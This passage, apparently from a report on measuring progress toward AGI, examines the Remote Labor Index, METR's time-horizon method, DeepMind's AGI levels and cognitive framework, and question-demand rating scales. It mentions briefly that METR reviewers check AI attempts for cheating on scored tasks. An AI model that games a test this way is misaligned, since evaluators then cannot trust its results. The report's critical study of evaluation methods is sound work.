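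Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what the paid professional delivered. According to Scale Labs, they grade it as failing, meeting or exceeding the standard. Three evaluators grade each project, and the majority decides. The published score, the automation rate, is the share of projects that meet or exceed the standard. A project that falls just short does not count towards the score, much as a client may have no use for a ring that is nearly the right shape.

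The best agent passed only 2.5% of projects at launch, or about six of the 240. In Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 reaches 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. (The Decoder reported 16.1% for Fable 5, based on the 218 projects that the testers could evaluate before the US government restricted access to the model.)

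Part of the increase may come from the harness. The newer models worked on a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI criticised each piece of work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had $150 per project, while the others had $50. The Center explains that Fable 5 costs more to run and that a weak harness would understate what models can do. Both points are fair, but readers still cannot tell how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from better models.

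The testers also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. After they adjusted it to match the human pass rate on earlier models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with the 6.25% that people had passed. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. One project suggests why an AI judge struggles. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it made was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI systems are still weak at operating that kind of software.

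The best model on GDPval was winning or tying about 74% of its comparisons when the Remote Labor Index leader was still scoring below 5%. Two tests of "economically valuable work" can therefore give very different results for the same generation of AI. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects include a lot of design, video and architecture, need specialised software, and usually take longer than GDPval's tasks. Both samples are legitimate, but anyone assessing whether AI can do "most" work would have to decide how much of each to include, and the charter gives no guidance on this.

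In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) of Epoch AI expect progress on both tests to correlate with real usefulness. They also point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could do the whole job.

### How METR gets a length in hours

METR's time horizon, which AGI Society includes among the proposed measures of AGI, expresses an AI's ability as the length of task it can complete. The length is how long the task takes a person. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works for two hours, and it usually finishes much sooner. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure, which covers mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity:

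1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one, two and four hours give two hours.
2. The AI attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%.

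Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula for the curve:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time. The number α is higher for a more capable AI, and β sets how steeply its success falls each time the task doubles in length. Suppose that an AI's results give α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, with time in minutes:

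| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 97% |
| 8 minutes | 92% |
| 32 minutes | 77% |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours 32 minutes | 23% |

This AI has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 8 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 26 minutes, where the curve passes through 80%. The forum user tdko reported that METR's 2025 figures for GPT-5 were similar, at 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes.

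The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate on individual tasks can be far from it. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and estimated that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024, according to its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). By May 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, though the 95% confidence interval is 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks.

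In November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. In one such task, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful.

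### Clean tasks and messy jobs

The graph of METR's results became very popular, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for sharing it as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR rejects that reading. Its tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. AI agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's first study, and much worse in a later study that scored the whole result.

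METR (2026) raises a problem that is harder to fix. The tasks that are easiest to use in tests are also the easiest to train on, because developers can train a model on any kind of task that a program can score. To avoid overestimating models, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies use for training, which would be difficult for a small non-profit.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's graph with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own research. At 80% reliability, the METR horizons Naam estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR horizons from scores on a different index, so the exact ratios are not very reliable. But METR's own findings about messy tasks suggest a gap in the same direction.

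Time horizons also do not carry over reliably to other kinds of work. METR found similar horizons in software and mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. On the Remote Labor Index, the success rate did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything it rose slightly. Models still cannot transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some coding jobs that would take a professional much longer. METR's method can't give a useful horizon for the index because it looks for the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%. METR accepts that the measure does not suit every set of tasks.

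Progress extends beyond software. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks from across the labour market. It found broad, continuous improvement, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas.

Even within software, an extra hour of human time does not always add the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They object to treating every doubling as an equal step in ability, but do not dispute the exponential growth.

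### Whose time, and how many people?

Nguyen and Fithian report that usually about four people attempted each task, and that for 29% of the tasks METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead. The people had about five years' relevant experience on average but were new to the project, so someone who already knew the code would often be faster. METR accepts this and says its two-hour tasks are best understood as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

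METR also leaves out failed attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. This has the opposite effect, making tasks seem shorter than they are. If one person finishes in two hours and another gives up after six, the task probably takes a typical person longer than two hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failures would make horizons 28% to 47% longer. A consistent error in task length as large as the usual difference between people's times would change horizons by a factor of 2.3.

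METR replies that the trend matters more than any one figure. Its tasks range from seconds to many hours, so a twofold error barely changes the estimated speed of progress. ErnestScribbler's results support this, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised one exception. Most of the longest tasks have no measured human times, so if the estimates for these are consistently wrong, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

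### Few long tasks

METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, raising the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only five take 16 hours or more. The estimated task length at which a strong model succeeds half the time therefore depends on a handful of tasks. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The METR author who explained these limits had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

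With so few long tasks, small choices in the analysis matter more. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered some recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR 2026). The mistake affected older models less because the set still included plenty of tasks that were too hard for them.

### Half the time or four times out of five

METR's first task-length estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% reliability and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. Depending on the reliability level chosen, the model appears able to do nearly two days' work or about an hour's. After the March correction, the 50% figure fell to 12 hours and the 80% figure rose slightly, according to tdko, but the first was still about ten times the second.

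The two figures could move in opposite directions because METR reads both from the same curve. The correction made the curve steeper, which brought the two points closer together. A model that improved only on very long tasks could also get a *lower* 80% horizon, because its curve would become flatter. METR says the 80% figure was something of an afterthought and recommends a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

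Some jobs need a success rate far above 80%. METR gives 98% as the level at which automating certain critical, hard-to-check tasks becomes worthwhile. On the invented curve above, the 98% horizon would be under a minute and a half, but real figures from that end of a curve are unreliable. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length, with almost none of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect AI would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

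METR defends the 50% success level as the easiest to estimate and says that the 80% trend is very similar. Those are good reasons to use the 50% level for tracking progress, but an employer deciding whether to hand over a day's work to an AI should care more about the 80% level.

### What work tests predict and what they can't diagnose

Work tests should predict job performance better than ability tests do, because they involve less guesswork. A model that makes good spreadsheets for GDPval will probably make good spreadsheets at work, whereas its score on Raven's puzzles is little help in predicting how well it makes them. But the prediction gets weaker the less the job resembles the test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks and none met its standard for an employee, including the two models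 at the top of Epoch's general index of AI ability.

A longer horizon does not translate directly into saved labour either. METR says that measuring how much an AI speeds up research would require recording how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing the rest themselves. An AI that needs help half as often may not halve the time people spend, because its remaining mistakes are likely to be more complicated.

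It is also hard to tell from a work test why an AI failed. If its design for an engagement ring is unacceptable, the AI may have misread the photograph, struggled with the 3D software or not known what good jewellery looks like. The score is the same in each case, so the developer would need something like separate ability tests to find the cause.

A work test also cannot show how a system acquired its skill. The charter uses the plural "systems", so a thousand specialised programs, each trained for one occupation, could satisfy it even if none of them could learn a new job. This would hardly matter to someone worried about employment. Chollet would say that the developers had produced a thousand skills without general intelligence, as would become obvious when a new occupation appeared.

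## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI and its 2026 cognitive framework

Google DeepMind has twice proposed a way to compare AI systems with people across the whole range of thinking. Its 2023 "Levels of AGI" is a table that rates systems from "Emerging" to "Superhuman" by how they compare with skilled adults. It included no tasks, so nobody could apply it rigorously. In March 2026 a DeepMind team published rules for a proper test, which would measure ten mental faculties and compare AI systems with a large sample of adults. The rules address many faults in earlier tests, but the paper's only example results are for imaginary systems. Most people also could not meet one of its benchmarks, which requires scoring above the human median in all ten faculties.

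### The table of levels

"Levels of AGI" (Morris et al., 2023) reviewed nine existing definitions of AGI before proposing its own. Some of these tied AGI to particular tasks. Gary Marcus had listed five, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had suggested giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues thought that failing some of Marcus's tasks might rule out AGI, but doubted that passing them would establish it.

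"Levels of AGI" judges systems by what they can do, regardless of how they work internally, and leaves out physical tasks. A system can qualify even if laws or customs prevent people from using it. The paper also defines stages of progress toward AGI instead of a single endpoint. Its table rates systems on performance, meaning how well they do a task compared with people, and generality, meaning the range of tasks they do that well.

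| Level | Required performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
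| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

To be rated at a given level, a general system has to perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, so they rated the models Emerging AGI overall. They thought Competent AGI best matched many older ideas of AGI, while the definition in OpenAI's charter was closer to Virtuoso AGI.

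"Levels of AGI" is more informative than arguing over whether ChatGPT "is" AGI. A 2023 issue of the newsletter Import AI expressed hope that policymakers could now point to the paper and move on, since it was "baselined against rough human performance, which is measurable".

### Why nobody could apply the levels

Human performance can be measured once someone has chosen a task and a group of people, but Morris and colleagues chose neither. They did not propose a benchmark because developing one was so complex and needed a wide range of views. They did describe what a benchmark should cover, from spatial reasoning to creativity, and wanted testers to keep adding tasks to it.

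"Levels of AGI" also leaves open how many tasks a system must pass. Its general rule is "most" tasks, and elsewhere it refers to a majority of the future benchmark, but it predicts that the eventual figure will be very high. A system that reached the median of skilled adults on 60% of tasks would be Competent AGI if a majority were enough, but would fall far short if the threshold were very high.

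The comparison group is just as vague. Percentiles are measured relative to adults who have the relevant skill, which for writing in English means people who are literate and fluent in the language. This sets a low bar for skill, and it is hard to know how to apply it to other tasks. "Skilled" programmers could be everyone who has finished an introductory course or only people who program for a living. A system at the 90th percentile of the first group might be below the median of the second.

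Morris and colleagues estimated that DALL-E 2, an image generator, was Expert, meaning at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults, because its pictures were better than most people could draw. But most people are not skilled at drawing, and "most" can mean fewer than 90%. The system might have done much worse against illustrators. Morris and colleagues call their ratings approximate and accept that clear ratings would need standard tasks.

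"Levels of AGI" places calculator software at Level 0, the lowest level, because it isn't AI, even though it can beat anyone at arithmetic. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's principle of judging systems by what they do.

### Ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Ryan Burnell and 12 colleagues, builds on the levels, and Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg worked on both papers. The newer paper begins by arguing that earlier attempts to measure progress, such as Chollet's 2019 paper and the battery by Hendrycks and colleagues, do not cover the full breadth of human thinking and lack robust comparisons with people.

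ARC tests only one kind of reasoning, so the complaint about breadth is fair. The complaint about human data is a fairer criticism of the battery, whose paper reported no full trial on humans, than of ARC, whose public puzzles more than 1,700 people have attempted. Both complaints also apply to DeepMind's own levels, which had no tasks and no human data.

The team drew its ten faculties from research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. The last two in the table are composites, which combine several of the others.

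| Faculty | What it covers | One of the abilities listed |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text | Recognising who is speaking |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | Controlling a mouse and keyboard |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills | Picking up a skill by watching someone |
| Memory | Keeping information over time | Remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop |
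| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Finding the likeliest explanation for some observations |
| Metacognition | Knowing about and controlling one's own thinking | Judging how likely an answer is to be right |
| Executive functions | Directing behaviour towards goals | Suppressing a habitual response |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in particular subjects | Devising a scientific experiment |
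| Social cognition | Interpreting social situations and responding to them | Negotiating |

Attention, metacognition and social cognition have no headings of their own in the 2025 battery. The 2026 framework also drops speed as a separate ability, because response times depend partly on hardware and the network. It calls for measuring speed across all the faculties instead, which avoids the battery's problem with slow servers.

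But choosing the ten faculties still took judgement. Burnell and colleagues call it a hypothesis that these are the important ones, and they think some aspects of human cognition will likely turn out not to matter in machines. Yet they also say that a system behind people in any one of the ten clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence. These two claims are in tension. The paper describes attention, for example, as critical for a system with limited cognitive resources, but a low score for focusing on one thing might hardly limit a machine with enough computing power to examine everything closely.

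### What each testing rule is for

Testers give the AI system a broad set of tasks, give the same tasks to people, and then draw a profile showing where the system ranks among those people in each faculty. Most of the detailed rules address faults in earlier tests.

| Rule | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|
| Each task targets a specific ability | GPT-5 lost points for working memory on tasks that also required it to edit pictures |
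| Questions stay private | Models may have seen public questions in training |
| Outsiders check the tasks and results | OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to its data |
| Difficulty varies, and some tasks are easy for people but hard for AI | Expert-level exams can miss simple failures |
| Each faculty has tasks in several formats | One awkward format can distort a score, as when GPT-4 had to read ARC's grids as digits |
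| Many people do the same tasks under the same conditions | The first baseline for ARC's private puzzles came from two people |
| Each faculty gets its own percentile | In an average, full marks in mathematics can make up for having no long-term memory |
| Testers report how uncertain each score is | Most benchmark papers compare models without any such statistics |

Some of these rules will be less effective than they seem. ARC Prize believes that private questions did not stop models from practising for its puzzles. Using several formats helps more, because practising one format then gives less of an advantage. The paper also doesn't name an outside checker, which matters because DeepMind competes with the companies whose systems it would be testing.

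Separate percentiles prevent strength in one faculty from hiding weakness in another, but strengths can still hide weaknesses within a faculty. Perception, for example, covers sight, hearing and text. If testers add up the results, which Burnell and colleagues describe as the simplest approach, a system that can't process sound could score above average for perception by being superb at reading. The team suggests item response theory as an alternative, a statistical method that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. It would handle questions of unequal difficulty better, but a single perception score would still be a poor description of a system that can process text but not sound.

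Percentiles can also mislead when a task is easy. The framework rates a system by the percentage of people it outperforms. If 60 out of 100 people get every question right, a perfect system outperforms only the other 40 and so appears below the median. Testers could avoid this by counting ties separately or adding harder questions.

The rule about uncertainty covers three sources of error: badly designed tasks, tasks that measure something other than the intended faculty, and random variation in a model's answers. Repeating a test will reveal the random variation, but not that a task measures the wrong faculty.

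### Whose median?

In the 2023 levels, the comparison group varies by task. The 2026 framework uses the same group for every task, a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the United States). Burnell and colleagues want to capture a wide range of human ability, but they also want to know how systems will handle real situations, which often require knowledge people gain through schooling and as adults.

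The change in comparison group matters most for specialist knowledge, such as law and medicine, which comes under memory. Suppose a typical adult scores 20% on a test of law, a typical lawyer scores 85% and an AI scores 50%. The AI is well above the 2026 median but, if "skilled adults" means lawyers, well below the 2023 one. Nearly every adult can follow a conversation, so the two comparison groups are almost the same for that skill.

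An AI could therefore beat the median adult in all ten faculties and still be worse than most practitioners at work that takes years of training. A broad sample of adults is suitable for testing whether a machine can think as well as people generally do, but an employer would do better to compare the AI with people who do the job.

Burnell and colleagues don't specify a sample size or a country. The country could matter a lot for social cognition, which includes following social norms, and for knowledge of history and culture.

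They do specify that people and machines should get the same instructions, examples, answer format and access to tools. This would have prevented the unequal preparation in the 2011 comparison between university staff and Q-learning.

### How many people are above the median in everything?

Burnell and colleagues illustrate the results with three made-up systems. One is below the human median in at least one faculty, and they say such a system has "significant cognitive weaknesses". Another is above the median in all ten. They describe this as matching at least 50% of the human sample and expect such a system to do well in many real situations. The third is at the 99th percentile in everything and can match almost anyone. (The caption under its profile sets a higher standard and puts it above the best human score in every faculty.)

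A system above the median in all ten faculties would naturally be called "human-level". The paper does not estimate how many people would meet that standard, but a simple calculation gives a rough estimate.

Half of all people are above the median in any one faculty. People's scores on different mental tests correlate, at about 0.45 to 0.50 on Ilić and Gignac's figures. If every pair of the ten faculties correlates at 0.5 and the scores follow a multivariate normal distribution (the many-variable version of the bell curve), exactly one person in 11, or about 9%, is above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, the share would be only one in 1,024 (0.5^10).

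One way to derive the 9% figure is to build a person's scores from 11 independent draws from the same bell curve. The score for each of the ten faculties is its own draw minus an eleventh draw shared by all ten, so any two scores correlate at 0.5. The person is above the median in every faculty only if the shared draw is the smallest of the 11. Each draw is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

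| Correlation between every pair of faculties | People above the median in all ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 9% |
| 0.7 | 17% |
| 1 | 50% |

The true correlation could well be higher than 0.5, because each faculty score would combine several tests, but even at 0.7, more than four in five people would fail.

With a correlation of 0.5, about 91% of the human sample would have "significant cognitive weaknesses" by the paper's description. The claim about matching at least half the sample also needs care, because it is a different half for each faculty. A system exactly at the median in all ten faculties would beat about 9% of people at everything, lose to another 9% at everything, and be better than the remaining 82% at some things and worse at others.

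So a system that misses this standard may still be as capable overall as a typical person. In the same model, a typical person's weakest faculty is at about the 14th percentile, and only about one person in 100,000 would be at the 99th percentile in all ten. If "human-level" means that a system's weakest faculty is at least as strong as most people's weakest faculty, a system whose lowest score was at the 20th percentile would qualify.

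There is a good argument for the stricter standard. Someone with a poor memory can work with someone whose memory is good, but a single system that is supposed to do anything people do might need to be at least average at everything. However, this argument compares the system with what people can do collectively, while "human-level" suggests a comparison with one person.

### Overlapping faculties

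Tasks are supposed to isolate each faculty, which will be difficult because the faculties overlap. The paper's appendix puts working memory under executive functions but notes that it also involves memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. It adds that psychologists often treat selective attention as an executive function too. Knowledge of one's own abilities comes under metacognition but could also count as world knowledge, which comes under memory. Spotting patterns in unfamiliar problems, the skill that ARC tests, comes under problem solving instead of reasoning.

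Burnell and colleagues give a rule for distinguishing learning failures from memory failures. A system that recalls old facts but cannot take in new ones has failed to learn, while one that learns something and later loses it has a memory failure. Most of the other overlaps between abilities have no such rule. A system that can't plan could score badly on both executive functions and problem solving, and its profile would then show one weakness as two.

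Nobody has yet shown how well the ten scores would predict performance outside the test. Burnell and colleagues think there are good theoretical reasons to expect a connection, since a system that cannot plan will probably struggle with long tasks, but they say researchers still need to demonstrate it. In the meantime, they recommend testing a system separately on the work it will do, and cite GDPval as an example of such a test.

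### A model or a whole system

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, instead of trying to isolate the model. Companies often do not disclose how their products work, and the parts may be hard to separate. A score for the model alone would also be a poor guide to how the product behaves in use. Burnell and colleagues point out that the human brain has specialised parts as well.

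Morris and colleagues had raised a related problem in 2023. They thought DALL-E 2 could produce Expert-level images but might be only Competent in practice, because most users could not write prompts that produced its best images.

When testers evaluate whole systems, the harness affects the result, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Burnell and colleagues compare this to concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. They also give the example of a history test that measures searching rather than memory because the system can search the internet. They want testers to decide what to allow in each case and to give people the same tools as the AI.

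Equal access to tools makes the comparison fairer, but the history test still wouldn't measure memory if everyone could search. Some parts of a harness also have no human equivalent, such as software that compresses a model's earlier reasoning. A company can build almost any tool into its product, so "built-in" does not separate the system's own abilities from outside help. A profile would have to specify the exact version of the system, including its tools.

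Giving people AI tools creates another difficulty, because the human standard then changes whenever the tools improve. A system could fall below "human level" without getting any worse, so this would be an odd way to track progress towards AGI over several years. It may be right for other purposes. Morris and colleagues argued that a self-driving car should be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative.

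### The Kaggle hackathon

The framework needed tests that did not exist yet. DeepMind found the largest gaps in tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. It asked the public to help fill them through a competition on Kaggle, Google's data-science website. The blog post announcing *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* listed $200,000 in prizes, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every category and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to build a benchmark and try it on leading models.

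Turn Bench, a set of simple games, was one of the winners for executive functions. Its co-creator describes the games in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, a player either gathers resources directly or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them later. The goal changes partway through, so the player may need to switch plans. In one game, Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then decided it had to finish what it had started.

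In the battle games, which resemble a simplified Pokémon contest, the player has to discover which creatures are strong against which. Qwen3-30B found the best match on its third turn but kept testing the others until about turn 13, just as the rules reversed. The co-creator suggests the model lacked working memory and flexibility. Poor working memory is a doubtful explanation because the prompt grew with every turn, so the model could probably still see what had worked. It may simply have been too cautious.

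Turn Bench falls well short of DeepMind's own rules. Its human baseline for the battle games was five people, who found them easy, and anyone can play the games online, so their format is public. To save money, the farm games also end in a win as soon as a model makes the right change of plan, which assumes that the model would nearly always go on to win. The co-creator acknowledges that scores depend on the wording of the prompt as well as on ability, and that there is no evidence that doing well at these games means doing well at real tasks.

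The co-creator also finds it strange to say that language models have cognitive abilities, since these are skills of a mind. DeepMind's framework avoids that argument by describing what a system can do without specifying how. But this choice makes it harder to justify using faculties that researchers identified by studying how human minds work.

Another idea in the same post shows how hard it is to isolate metacognition. Asking a model how confident it is may just produce a plausible number, so testers could make it bet instead. If a right answer wins $1, a wrong one loses $3 and abstaining costs nothing, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. This assumes that the model maximizes its average winnings regardless of risk. A cautious model that was 80% sure might abstain, and the test would wrongly record it as less confident.

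Another entry for executive functions, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), asked models to schedule workers' shifts. Ordinary optimisation software can find the best possible schedule, so the benchmark gives each answer a score out of 100 instead of just a pass or fail. The problems range from 105 slots to 3,360. These were the four leading models:

| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
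| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 | 71.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 | 63.1 |

Scores fall clearly as the problems grow. GPT-5.4 came second overall but last of these four on the largest problems. There are no human scores, so the results cannot yet go into one of DeepMind's profiles, and few people could schedule thousands of shifts by hand. A system with the optimisation software built in could presumably get full marks without doing the planning itself, and DeepMind's preference for testing whole systems seems to allow that.

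There is less information about the overall winners. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that DeepMind announced the results on 1 June and that one of the four main prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also repeats a complaint from the forum Hacker News that an AI had obviously written another winning entry. The article is an opinion piece on a site about software-building tools, and it neither names that entry nor gives evidence. A benchmark written by AI could still be valid, so it matters more whether the judges checked that the winning benchmarks measured the intended faculties.

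On 24 November 2026 DeepMind launched another benchmark on Kaggle, Humanity's First Exam, described as a test of reliability with 544 prompts (Kelly, 2026, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). The prompts are simple, everyday questions that a model is supposed to get right every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). This requirement directly addresses the random variation that the March framework listed as a source of uncertainty. DeepMind is also offering $50,000 in a three-week competition to find tasks that the best models still fail. Tasks collected that way can show that models still make simple mistakes, but not how often they make them in ordinary use.

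## Rating the demands of each test question

Google DeepMind's framework calls for tasks that each target one faculty, which is difficult because the faculties overlap. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) kept tasks that draw on several abilities and rated how much of each ability every question demands. They used these ratings to train a predictor of which of 16,108 questions each of 15 language models would answer correctly. The predictions were fairly good even for benchmarks not used to train it. However, a single language model supplied the ratings, and good predictions do not prove that the scales measure the abilities they are named after.

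The team includes José Hernández-Orallo, who had worked on the anytime test. Nature published a version of the paper in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*. The method sets no threshold for AGI, but it deals with confounds such as the picture editing in GPT-5's working memory tests.

### The scales

Eleven of the 18 scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover things that make a question harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the question has appeared online or in a textbook, so a low rating is a sign of possible contamination. Volume depends on how long a competent person would need to answer the question. A question with ten easy sums that must all be right is harder than a question with one, but it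 needs no better grasp of arithmetic. A separate figure, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

Each scale runs from 0 to 5+ and has a rubric that describes every level and gives three examples. One question the team shows with its ratings is a medical calculation about a 58-year-old man. It comes from a benchmark that requires models to find the relevant patient details, recall the right formula and do the arithmetic.

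| Rating | What the question demands |
|---|---|
| 5 | Applied science, which includes medicine |
| 4 | Natural science |
| 3 | Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, atypicality |
| 2 | Attention, finding relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, formal science, volume |
| 1 | Verbal expression, judging what one knows |
| 0 | Abstraction, understanding other minds, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge, social science |

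The ratings suggest that a model would be more likely to fail this question because it did not know enough medicine than because it got the sum wrong, although someone who saw only the sum might call it a maths question.

Each level is supposed to mean the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 should be able to answer a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 question and one in 1,000 a level 4 question. The team based this rule on education statistics, not on people's answers to the questions.

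Tying each level to the share of people who would answer correctly does not fit all of the team's own examples. In the Sally-Anne task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may be level 4 for understanding other minds, which would mean that about one person in 1,000 gets it right, but most children can do it by about the age of five. Level 4 in understanding other minds may therefore be much easier than level 4 in chemistry, and comparing a model's scores across the two scales could mislead.

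### GPT-4o as the rater

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated every question on every scale. For each rating, it received the question and the rubric and reasoned step by step before giving a number. People in the study took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale. At that rate, one person would have needed roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours for all 289,944 ratings.

Five of the authors checked a sample of 50 questions for each scale, with three people rating each question. If their ratings differed by two levels or more, they discussed the question until they agreed. Otherwise the majority decided. GPT-4o's agreement with these final ratings averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales. The raters' agreement with one another before discussion averaged 0.83, and researchers usually consider anything above 0.7 good.

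These figures are less reassuring than they look, because the preprint calls them correlations in one place and values of an agreement index, r_WG, in another. If they are r_WG values, the usual formula implies a typical difference of about 0.9 of a level between GPT-4o and the people. Errors of that size may average out over thousands of questions, but they make the rating of any single question fairly rough. Using raters from outside the team would also have better tested whether other people understand the rubrics in the same way.

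### Reading an ability off a curve

The method borrows from item response theory, the statistical approach that DeepMind's team suggested for combining results. Its simplest version is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

If a test-taker's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty and 88% if it is two units higher. Fuller versions of the model add a number for how sharply a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and another for lucky guesses.

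Item response theory normally estimates a question's difficulty from the answers of a group of test-takers. When the test-takers are AI models, the group changes every few months, and adding new models can change the scores of all the others. The method also can't estimate the difficulty of a question that nobody has answered. Zhou and colleagues avoid both problems by rating the demands of each question, so a model's ability score depends only on its own answers.

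To measure Llama 3.1 405B's ability in natural science, for example, they worked out its success rate at each level of that scale and fitted a falling S-shaped curve. The curve crosses 50% at level 4.3, so the model's ability score is 4.3. The model got 62% of these questions right. If the test had contained 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest questions, that average would have fallen below 40%, but the ability score would have stayed the same.

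The team counts a question towards a scale only if none of its other demands has a higher rating. The medical question, rated 5 for applied science and 3 for logical reasoning, counts towards applied science but not logical reasoning, because a model that failed it might have reasoned well but lacked the medical knowledge. For natural science, this rule left 3,785 of the 16,108 questions.

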